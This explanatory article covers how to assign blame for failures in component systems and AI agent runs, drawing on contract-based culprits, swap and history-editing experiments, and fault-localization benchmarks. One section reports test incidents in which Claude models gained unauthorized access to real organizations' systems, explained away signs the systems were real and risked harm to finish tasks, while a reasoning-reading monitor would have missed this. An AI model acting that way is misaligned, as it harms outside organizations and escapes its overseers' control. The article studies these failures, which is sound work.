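Knowing which step made a run fail doesn't tell a developer what to repair. If the refund run went wrong when the agent read the outdated policy page, the shop could change the search index, the payment tool, the prompt or the model. Engineers who assemble systems from different suppliers' components have a similar problem, and sometimes they must also settle who pays for the damage. One approach is to write a contract for each component that states how it must respond to its inputs, and then ask, as *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (2015) puts it, "what would have been the outcome if component C had behaved correctly?"

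### Blame by contract

*Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) uses an example from surgery. A coordinator compares a patient's blood oxygen with a threshold. If the oxygen is too low, the coordinator must order the laser scalpel off and the ventilator on; otherwise, it must order the reverse. Two controllers pass these orders to the devices. The laser and the ventilator must never be on together, because a laser can cause burns or a fire where oxygen is highly concentrated.

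In the failing trace, the oxygen is 98 and the threshold is 95, but the coordinator orders the laser off and the ventilator on. The laser controller then turns the laser on anyway. The coordinator and the laser controller have both violated their contracts, while the ventilator controller has satisfied its contract.

| | Order to laser | Laser | Order to ventilator | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
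| What happened | off | on | on | on |
| Coordinator corrected | on | on | off | off |
| Laser controller corrected | off | off | on | on |

To fill in the last two rows, we keep the system's inputs unchanged and replace the suspected component's output with what its contract requires. Components that met their contracts respond correctly to any new input. Other faulty components keep their recorded outputs, because the trace is our only evidence of how they misbehave.

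If a contract allows several outputs, there are several reconstructed runs. Wang and colleagues define

$$p(A) = \frac{\text{reconstructed runs that meet the specification}}{\text{all reconstructed runs}}$$

where $A$ is the set of components we correct. They call $A$ a culprit if $p(A) = 1$, and report only culprits that contain no smaller one. Here the coordinator and the laser controller are each a culprit alone.

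Timing makes the reconstruction harder. If we correct only one component's log, the logs may describe a run that could never happen, because the other components reacted to the original mistake. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) therefore cuts each log back to the longest part that could also have occurred if the suspect had behaved correctly. It then considers every continuation in which no further contract is broken. The suspect is a cause if none of these runs violates the specification.

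A test of this method used a model of a pacemaker in which two components had broken their contracts. One paced the heart's upper chamber 200 milliseconds after the last beat of the lower chamber, when it should have waited at least 850. The other had failed to send a signal. Sending the signal would not have prevented the early pulse, so only the first component was to blame.

This kind of analysis can blame only components that broke a contract, so it avoids a problem with the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which looking up the customer's order can be a cause of the wrong refund. But somebody has to write the contracts, and together they must guarantee the specification, or the analysis can miss a faulty component. Wang and colleagues show that if the coordinator's contract mistakenly permits the commands it gave, the analysis blames the laser controller alone.

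### What could a contract for a model be?

For the refund run, the shop might write these contracts:

| Part | Possible contract | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Return only policies that are in force | no |
| Model | Refuse any refund outside the limit on the page | yes |
| Prompt | Tell the model to check the date of a policy | no |
| Payment tool | Pay what the agent requests | yes |

With these contracts, the search tool is a culprit. The prompt is also a culprit only if the page had a date and the model would have acted on it. But if the search tool only has to return the page that best matches the query, and the prompt only has to describe the job, then every part met its contract and the shop still paid a late refund. These weaker contracts together don't guarantee the specification, so the shop has to strengthen one of them. It could strengthen the payment tool's, since a program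 can enforce a 30-day limit more reliably than a language model.

A tool's contract can be an ordinary rule about inputs and outputs. A prompt is a fixed text, so its contract specifies what it must contain. A model's contract usually has to be statistical, such as "refuse at least 99% of late refunds when the current policy is in view". One wrong refund doesn't show that the model broke this contract. If the model pays in 3 of 20 reruns, it very probably broke it, because a model that met the standard would pay that often in only about one in a thousand such tests. For the same reason, $p(A)$ will rarely be exactly 1 when a language model is among the parts, so a developer has to estimate it from reruns and choose a threshold below 1.

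### Swapping one part at a time

A developer can also replace a part and continue the run, without writing a contract first. A successful replacement leaves an important question open in each case:

| Change | If it prevents the failure, what remains open |
|---|---|
| Swap the model | The new model may be making up for a fault elsewhere |
| Replace a tool's result | The tool may have returned exactly what the agent requested |
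| Edit the history | Either the model or the scaffold could have handled the original history better |
| Change the scaffold | A new check may catch the mistake without removing its source |

For example, a model that checks its sources more carefully might notice the old page's date and refuse the refund. The shop might then want to use that model, but the outdated page would still be in the shop's index.

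The effect of a swap can also depend on the other parts. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, had coding agents fix 304 bugs in Python projects, using seven models and three versions of one scaffold. In one version the model edits files itself, and in another it hands viewing and editing to sub-agents. These are the shares of bugs that two of the models fixed when they started from correct code:

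| Model | Edits files itself | Uses sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.8% | 48.4% |

Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.4-mini gains 19 percentage points in the first scaffold and loses 12 in the second. A developer who tried the swap in only one scaffold would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. She should test all four combinations of model and scaffold before blaming either one.

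### Changing what the agent remembers

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to alter the history an agent sees while leaving the rest of the restored run alone:

- Heal it, by removing earlier errors.
- Re-attribute part of it, by presenting the same words as coming from somebody else.
- Replace it with a placebo, a history of the same length with harmless or idealized content.
- Inject an error that never occurred.

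In a placebo experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, Liu and colleagues had agents play 80 rounds of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. They then replaced nearly all of the record with invented cooperative rounds, which raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. Weaker models changed less. The two histories were equally long, so length alone can't explain the original lack of cooperation.

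In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the apparent source of a false claim affects how often models reject it. They put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and told the model to check its work. They then presented the identical statement as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. The most effective label raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points, a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 wrong claims in its own reasoning, but it rejected 26 of them when they were labelled as memory entries and one when they were labelled as tool output.

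Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail to correct themselves largely because of how the scaffold labels text. However, the relabeled claim was a second copy, so the model saw it twice, and controls on one model showed that setting the copy apart with brackets or tags explained part of the increase. Models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabeling exposed errors more than it improved answers. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can fail to catch a mistake it is able to catch. The developer could change the labels, and the model's maker could train it to check its own claims as strictly as other people's, but the rejection rates don't determine which of them should act.

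When an agent uses tools, editing only its history can create a situation that no real run would produce. For example, we might delete a wrong payment from the history but leave it in the shop's accounts. To measure the payment's whole effect, we have to return to the point before it or change the history and the accounts together.

### A wrong fact in one search result

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested agents that answer questions through several searches, or hops. They injected an error by changing one fact in the documents from one hop, then let the agent continue. In one case, the agent had to name the president of the country that set up a commission with Indonesia. At the second hop, they replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison". The agent kept searching, then reported that it could not find the president's name.

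| Altered hop | Cases | Correct answer anyway | Answer repeats the false fact | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

Agents usually recovered from errors at the first two hops. They recovered less often at the third, which may be partly due to the questions, since only one of the two collections had third-hop cases. The documents in the index remained correct, so a later search could find the true fact, whereas the shop's outdated page would come back every time.

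Most wrong answers didn't contain the false fact, so searching the answer for it would often miss the corrupted document. Pothuru and colleagues compared three better methods for finding the altered hop when the final answer was wrong. All three methods had access to the right answer.

| Method | Altered hop 1 (91 failures) | Altered hop 2 (51 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the log | 43% | 49% |
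| Repeat one search on clean documents, keep the later hops | 88% | 59% |
| Repeat one search on clean documents, rerun everything after it | 92% | 14% |

Both repair methods try hop 1 first and stop as soon as the answer is right, which favors them when hop 1 was altered. This probably also explains the 14%. If the error was at hop 2 and we rerun everything after hop 1, the agent gets clean documents at hop 2 too, so the answer improves and the method attributes the error to hop 1. Wang and colleagues' rules would prevent this mistake, because hop 1 broke no contract and hop 2 would keep its faulty output while we tested anything else. Keeping that output in an agent run means putting the false fact back whenever the agent reaches the corresponding search.

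Keeping all the later hops has the opposite weakness. If the agent based its third search on a false fact from the first, correcting only the first leaves the third still based on that fact. At hop 2, the advantage of this method over reading the log could be due to chance (p = 0.33). Pothuru and colleagues also did no placebo reruns.

### Damage that stays in the repository

An agent's mistakes can remain after its run ends. ChainSWE groups related bugs from the same project into 100 chains, most with three bugs. In the clean condition, the agent starts each bug with the developers' correct fixes for the earlier ones. In the inherited condition, it starts with the code left by its own earlier fixes. Jin and colleagues also tested a third condition, which adds the conversation from the earlier bugs to the inherited code.

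On average over all models and scaffolds, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs with clean code, 36.5% with inherited code, and 36.9% with inherited code and the conversation. The clean-code condition is the nearest measured case to a healed history, although it heals the files rather than the agent's memory. The results also help separate the effects of the files and the conversation, since restoring the files raised the average fix rate by about 22 percentage points, while adding the conversation to inherited code raised it by only 0.4.

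In the inherited condition, GPT-5.5 fixed 63% of first bugs but only 28% of third bugs. The later bugs were not inherently harder, since in the clean condition it fixed 61% of first bugs and 76% of third bugs.

Jin and colleagues attribute a failure to the inherited code if the same agent fixed the same bug in the clean condition. With the scaffold that keeps the full history, 318 of 663 later failures (48%) meet this criterion. Two attempts can differ by luck, but the overall success rates give a similar figure. Success on the second bug fell from 64.3% in the clean condition to 39.3% with inherited code, so the inherited code accounts for 25 of the roughly 61 failures in every 100 attempts, or 41%.

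In cases where Jin and colleagues could trace the damage to a single file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later fix then failed because it depended on the missing changes. The omission is a but-for cause of the later failure, but whether the agent was at fault depends on what it had to deliver. If it only had to resolve the reported bug, the problem was the incomplete report. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests check requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports.

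### Turning a diagnosis into a repair

A repair tool needs the type of error as well as its location. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) train one classifier to pick the faulty step and another to name the type of error. When the second classifier read only the selected step, the agent, step and type were all correct in 77.5% of cases, compared with 69.3% when it read the whole run. Later steps are often consequences of the error, so they can mislead the classifier about the original error. These runs contained planted errors, and naturally occurring errors were much harder to locate.

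Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, go on to change the system. Their tool, FlowFixer, works on agents that people assemble from connected blocks, or nodes, on platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n. It proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes checks for each node, which are in effect contracts. A node that plans a trip must run after the one that gathers travel information, and its plan must fit the budget.
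2. FlowFixer gives each node a score that rises with the number of failed checks and with how early the node runs. It blames the node with the highest score.
3. A language model assigns one of 16 root causes, such as a poor prompt, a missing input check or an unavailable service.
4. Each root cause has a repair strategy. A poor prompt calls for stricter instructions, and a faulty branch calls for a change to the workflow's structure.
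5. FlowFixer drafts a patch by inserting, removing, replacing, appending or swapping nodes or settings. It discards patches that conflict with the checks and runs the remaining ones.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of failures, outperforming other methods by 11.9% to 27.6%. Running the patched workflow gives much better evidence than a convincing explanation, but as with replacing a single step, a successful repair doesn't prove that FlowFixer blamed the right node. FlowFixer's preference for early nodes is a guess about where errors begin, whereas Gössler and Aştefănoaei work out which later behavior a fault could have affected. And if the language model writes a check that is too weak, a faulty node can pass it, just as the surgical coordinator satisfied a mistaken contract.

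### Test agents that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described six test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could approach.

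Anthropic first diagnosed the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It noted that the models seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise, though it also criticized how far one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had gone. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this diagnosis and identified two faults in the models' conduct: a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

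The new evidence came largely from component tests. Anthropic restored recorded runs at chosen points, edited what the model saw and let it continue, with another model imitating the tools. For Mythos 5, the results included:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add signs that the systems are real | At one point, it acknowledged this in about 88% of continuations instead of 11%, but acted about as often |
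| State outright that a host is on the public internet | It always abandoned the original plan, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Add a reminder of which systems are in scope | It stopped in 90% of continuations |
| Place the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |

If the model had acted as it did because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed its actions. The first row is therefore evidence against the July diagnosis, which relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In another test, Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs from the run one at a time and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas during the run it had clearly identified only about 1% as such.

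Reruns also changed the assessment of a newer research model. The model had stopped its attack by itself after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck.

These tests are limited because the edited histories still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and because language models graded the results. Anthropic also compared models in a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

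The misconfiguration and the models' conduct were both but-for causes. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been isolated, and none would have happened if the models had left the real systems alone. As with the lightning and the match in the wet forest, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the counterfactuals give no reason to repair one rather than the other. For that we need a standard for each part:

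| Part | Standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | No route to the internet | The connection was open |
| Prompt | True, and clear about which systems are in scope | It was wrong about the connection and set no limits |
| Monitoring | Detect harm to outsiders in time to stop it | Nobody noticed until a later review |
| Model | Don't act against a system without good reason to think it is in scope | The models acted on weak or biased assumptions |

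The standard for judging the model is the most open to dispute. If a model only has to act reasonably on what its prompt tells it, much of the conduct was excusable, at least early in the runs. Anthropic's September assessment applies a stricter standard: "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." Under that standard, a false prompt doesn't excuse a model that ignores good evidence that the prompt is false.

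Another incident makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The two tests differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

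Wang and colleagues point out that correcting a minimal culprit saves money because engineers need not replace every faulty component. That is sensible if the only aim is to prevent the same failure, but closing the connection would leave the models' conduct unchanged, and that conduct could combine with a different mistake in the next test. The parts also may not fail independently. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

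## Judging whether a localization method works

A developer usually can't tell from a diagnosis alone whether it is right, so she has to rely on how well the method did on earlier failures whose causes were already known. Software engineers scored fault localization methods this way for years before they tested two assumptions behind the scores: that programmers use the output in the way the scoring was designed for, and that the faults in the tests resemble real ones.

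### Lessons from software

Researchers commonly score methods such as Ochiai and Tarantula by the position of the faulty line in the ranked list. This assumes that a programmer reads the list from the top and recognizes the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested these assumptions with 34 developers. In the main comparison, 24 of them looked for one fault in a Tetris game and another in an XML library, using a ranked list for one and ordinary debugging tools for the other. The list helped the most skilled participants find the Tetris fault faster, but it gave no significant benefit on the harder XML fault.

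For the other ten developers, Parnin and Orso moved the XML fault up its list from position 83 to 16 and the Tetris fault down its list from 7 to 35. Neither change had a significant effect, although only a large effect would have been detectable in groups this small. The developers' behavior helps explain this result. They jumped around the list instead of reading it in order, and of ten who clicked on the faulty line, nine didn't recognize the fault and kept searching, for another ten minutes on average.

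Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization*, examined the faults themselves. Most earlier studies had used artificial faults, which people or programs had planted in working code. Pearson and colleagues took ten published claims that one method was better than another and tested them on both kinds of fault:

| | 2,995 artificial faults | 310 real faults |
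|---|---|---|
| Claims with statistically significant support | 7 of 10 | none with a meaningful effect |
| Claims with a difference large enough to matter | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Every claim was either refuted on the real faults or had no significant, practical support. One reason is that some methods make small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and observe which changes affect the failing tests. An artificial fault is often a change of this kind, so these methods can find it by undoing it. Real faults often involve missing code or several lines, which a single small change can't repair.

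### Labels written by people

Human experts labeled the responsible agent and step in each of the 184 failed agent runs in Who&When, the collection used in several earlier comparisons. When it appeared in 2025, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%. DeFA has since reached 49–53% accuracy on the exact step with 2026 models. LongRCA Bench, also from 2026, contains longer runs that failed naturally, and Shen and colleagues report that strong models have low exact-step accuracy on it.

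A localization method can score low because its answer is wrong or because the label is wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MP-Bench, which shows how much experts differ. For 289 runs, three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

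Experts sometimes blame different steps of the same run because they disagree about what the agents should have done. For example, one may expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. Even one expert may find several mistakes in a run. In TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four.

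In and colleagues therefore score a ranked list of steps instead of a single answer, and give more credit when the steps that most experts marked are ranked near the top. On this scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs averaging 33 steps, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs averaging 8 steps, where guessing scored 0.31. They conclude that earlier scores were low because of the single-label design, not because the models lacked ability. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a ranking score gives partial credit, so 0.44 can't be compared with 14.2%, and because the models were newer than those in the 2025 test.

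Experts can agree much more when they have a precise rule. Barke and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 for AgentRx's labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions a collection in which annotators agreed 89.1% of the time on whether a step was correct, neutral or incorrect. MP-Bench's experts, by contrast, were deliberately given no guidance on which approach was right.

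Agreement between experts also depends on how it is counted. Suppose one expert marks steps 5 and 9 of a 33-step run, and another marks steps 5 and 20. They agree on one of the three steps that either of them marked (33%), but on 31 of all 33 steps (94%). A developer needs to know which figure a benchmark reports before relying on its labels.

### Checking labels by restarting the agent

Some benchmarks supply more than a log and a label. TraceElephant, for example, gives a diagnosing model the full record of what each agent saw and an environment where it can rerun steps. The reruns raised agreement with the human labels by only three percentage points, but agreement does not show whether the labels were right.

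Shen and colleagues had four language models read 47 failed coding runs and name the first mistake in each, which gave 162 labels and 26 answers of "no mistake". To test the labels, they restarted the coding agent just before and just after the labeled steps, at least 16 times on each side, and compared the success rates. For a smaller set of runs, they also collected labels from a human annotator and from Claude Opus 5.5 under the same conditions.

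| Who chose the step | Tested labels at which the success rate did not fall |
|---|---|
| Four language models | 107 of 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 12 |
| Human annotator | 5 of 10 |

Only 7 of the four models' 188 answers named the step with the largest measured drop. The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of 57 runs, and adding a GPT-6 model reduced this to 3. (The 57 include ten successful runs, in eight of which the GPT-6 models reported a mistake.)

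This doesn't show that two thirds of the labels were wrong, because with 16 restarts on each side, a true drop of 10 percentage points would often go unnoticed. If the success rate fell from 45% to 35%, the measured rate would stay the same or rise about a third of the time. Restarts, like fresh draws, also miss the mistakes that the agent makes nearly every time. Even so, the labels are a poor guide to when the agent should start over. Abandoning a run at the point that the restarts identified raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while abandoning it where a model had placed its label lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points.

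### Planted errors

Researchers can plant an error in a run so that they know where it went wrong without asking experts. AgenTracer's collection combines planted errors with labels from counterfactual replay. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, all with planted errors. Its pipeline exactly replays the first part of a successful run, introduces an error at one step and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs in which the error turned success into failure.

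Labeling a planted error as the cause when a previously successful run fails has a better causal basis than a reader's guess, but the failure doesn't prove that the error caused it. Luan and colleagues found that successful runs often fail when repeated unchanged, so researchers need placebo reruns, with no error planted, to estimate how often the runs would have failed anyway.

Planted errors can also be recognizable for reasons unrelated to the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 *Who&When Pro* runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be put away before it has found the book. Recognizing this mistake should require comparing the claim with an earlier step. But a simple classifier that saw one step at a time and counted its words picked the step with the error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which read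 each run in full, picked the correct step in 58.8% of them.

Missing reasoning was an even simpler clue. The pipeline introduced errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and when ALFAgent resumed afterward, its steps no longer contained written reasoning. Naming the last step with any reasoning as the faulty one was correct 99.7% of the time. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. After the researchers filled the empty reasoning fields with ordinary text about the task, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9, so these two models, which had not trained on the labels, relied on the clue much less.

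Another benchmark, AFTraj, has both planted and natural failures, which makes it possible to compare scores on the two:

| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier that uses a model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

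The classifier that uses internal states ranks first overall but is far behind both language models on natural failures. Planted errors make up 66% of the test, and the classifier would lose first place if they made up less than 63%. This closely resembles what Pearson and colleagues found with software. The comparison between planted and natural failures is imperfect because all the coding failures in AFTraj were planted, while most of the failures in tool-using tasks were natural. Within the tool-using tasks alone, the gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

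The scoring rule can make bad answers look good even when the labels are right. Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a team were at fault, commonly gives partial credit for naming some of them. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on this measure, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer must name exactly the right agents, blaming everyone scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%. A diagnosis that blames every agent doesn't help a developer, so the exact score is more useful here.

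### Always naming the last step

A method can also score well by guessing where labels usually are. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared methods with three rules that ignore a run's content: always name the first, middle or last step.

| Failed runs | Number | Best rule | Accuracy of the rule | Best method in the main comparison |
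|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop requests, Llama 8B | 110 | last | 96% | 12% |
| Airline requests, Llama 8B | 34 | last | 88% | 53% |
| Airline requests, Llama 70B | 39 | last | 67% | 31% |
| Airline requests, Qwen 7B | 47 | last | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, long runs | 58 | last | 12% | 17% |
| Who&When, short runs | 126 | first | 16% | 30% |

The rule does so well in the first three rows because those agents mostly failed by giving up. An agent that hands the customer to a human without changing the reservation has taken no wrong action to label, so Naagarajan and Streif label the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When they told a language model about this convention, its accuracy on the second row's runs rose from 41% to 85%. Before that, it had mostly been looking for an earlier cause.

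They also used replay to check which failures had a decisive step in a stricter sense. After each step of a failed run, they applied the correct actions to the database and checked whether these could still produce the required result. Some step made that impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. The share was 36% for airline requests and 2% for shop requests. In the 38 labeled runs with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with an expected 42% for random guessing, which was that high because many of these runs were very short.

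The figure of 66 in 596 depends heavily on the agent and the task. The same check found a decisive step in 87% of a GPT-4.1 agent's failures on telephone support tasks and in 8% of a coding agent's failures. The check also excludes some errors that a developer may well want to correct. For example, an agent that has misread a policy may have almost no chance of succeeding, but the misreading doesn't count as decisive if someone who knew the right actions could still rescue the task.

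To find out whether a method does better than a positional rule, we calculate its gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule}$$

1. Apply the three positional rules to every run with a labeled step.
2. Choose the best rule on a random half of the runs, and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this with many random halves and average the results. Choosing and scoring the rule on the same runs would make it look slightly better than it is.
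3. Subtract this average from the method's accuracy.
4. Resample the runs to get a confidence interval for the gain, and test whether the difference could be due to chance. If several methods are being compared, correct for the number of tests.

For example, always naming the first step is right in 20 of Who&When's 126 short runs, or 15.9%. A method called RAFFLES is right in 65, or 51.6%, so its gain is 35.7 percentage points. (Choosing the rule on separate halves would lower the rule's accuracy to about 14% and raise the gain slightly.) The table gives the same calculation for other published results, including those of CHIEF, another recent method:

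| Method | Short runs | Gain | Long runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in the original 2025 paper | 25.4% | +9.5 | 8.6% | −3.4 |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | +27.0 | 20.7% | +8.6 |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | 27.6% | +15.5 |
| CHIEF | not given | not given | 29.3% | +17.2 |

The confidence intervals include zero for both of the original results and for AgenTracer on long runs. AgenTracer scores 42.9% with access to the task's correct answer and 37.3% without it. The choice of rule also matters, since always naming the second step is right in about 26% of the short runs, slightly better than the best original result. RAFFLES would still beat that rule by about 26 points, so the newer methods are using information from the runs.

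A method that analyzes a run well can still have a negative gain if its definition of the decisive step differs from the one used for the labels. A positive gain shows only that the method predicts the labels better than a simple rule does, so the labels still need checking.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

Canale and Soulis avoid labels by scoring the correction a model proposes. Their benchmark, ReplayRCA, compares the agent's success rate after the correction with its rate in placebo reruns. They tested 13 models on 62 failures. Scores ranged from +32.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7, whose confidence interval was +40 to +63. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

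The models' ranking also depends on how much they reason before answering. At a higher reasoning setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth. The other Claude models also ran below their highest setting, so the published ranking probably understates them.

To test the last-step rule, Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, and they conclude that the rule doesn't carry over to their benchmark. But the model kept more than half of its score, because it could still choose the correction and some of these runs needed only the right final action to succeed. When models chose the last step without being told to, their corrections succeeded 90% of the time.

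They also checked whether scoring the models against labels would have ranked them the same way. They had no human labels, so they treated the step that most of the other models chose as correct.

| Model | Rank by repair | Rank by agreement with the other models' step | Causal repair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 3 | +51.3 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 11 | +47.1 | 65% |
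| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | +45.2 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 1 | +42.9 | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 8 | +32.3 | 68% |

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. With so few models, that is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The repair ranking also isn't very stable. When Canale and Soulis ranked the models on random halves of the failures, the resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 on average. Noise could therefore explain much of why labels and repair agree so weakly. The popular step was still somewhat informative, since corrections there scored +48.1 on average, compared with +30.5 elsewhere.

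Individual diagnoses can be unreliable even when a method scores well on average over many failures. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its average score changed by less than 4 points, but it chose a different step in 26% of them. The score for an individual failure changed by 21 points on average.

Explaining a failure afterward may also be a different skill from preventing one. In a second test, models watched runs without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action just before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on this test than when it diagnosed the same failures afterward. It often used its one replacement early in the run to make the agent look something up, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference.

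All these results come from simulated office work. The 62 failures involve only compensation for late deliveries and product recalls, and 41 of them come from one small agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points between two models would take about 84 failures, and a difference of 5 points about 337. Collecting more failures may be difficult as agents improve. In 210 attempts at the delivery tasks, a stronger agent produced only three failures that it repeated consistently, and it usually recovered from those when restarted. Scoring repairs requires failures that recur, so the method may be least informative about the occasional failures of the best agents.

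### Questions to ask about a diagnosis

- What does the diagnosis mean by the decisive step: the first mistake, the largest drop in the chance of success, or the last point at which the agent could recover?
- Did someone carry out the proposed correction and check the outcome, or did a model only read the log?
- How often did the run succeed when the agent repeated its original action, and how many reruns were there on each side?
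- Did new reruns, made after the step was chosen, confirm the benefit?
- Did the restored run match the original closely enough, as a replay certificate of the kind that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose would show?
- Does the method give the same answer when asked again?
- Has it beaten the best positional rule on natural failures of similar agents?
- Can it answer that no single step was decisive?
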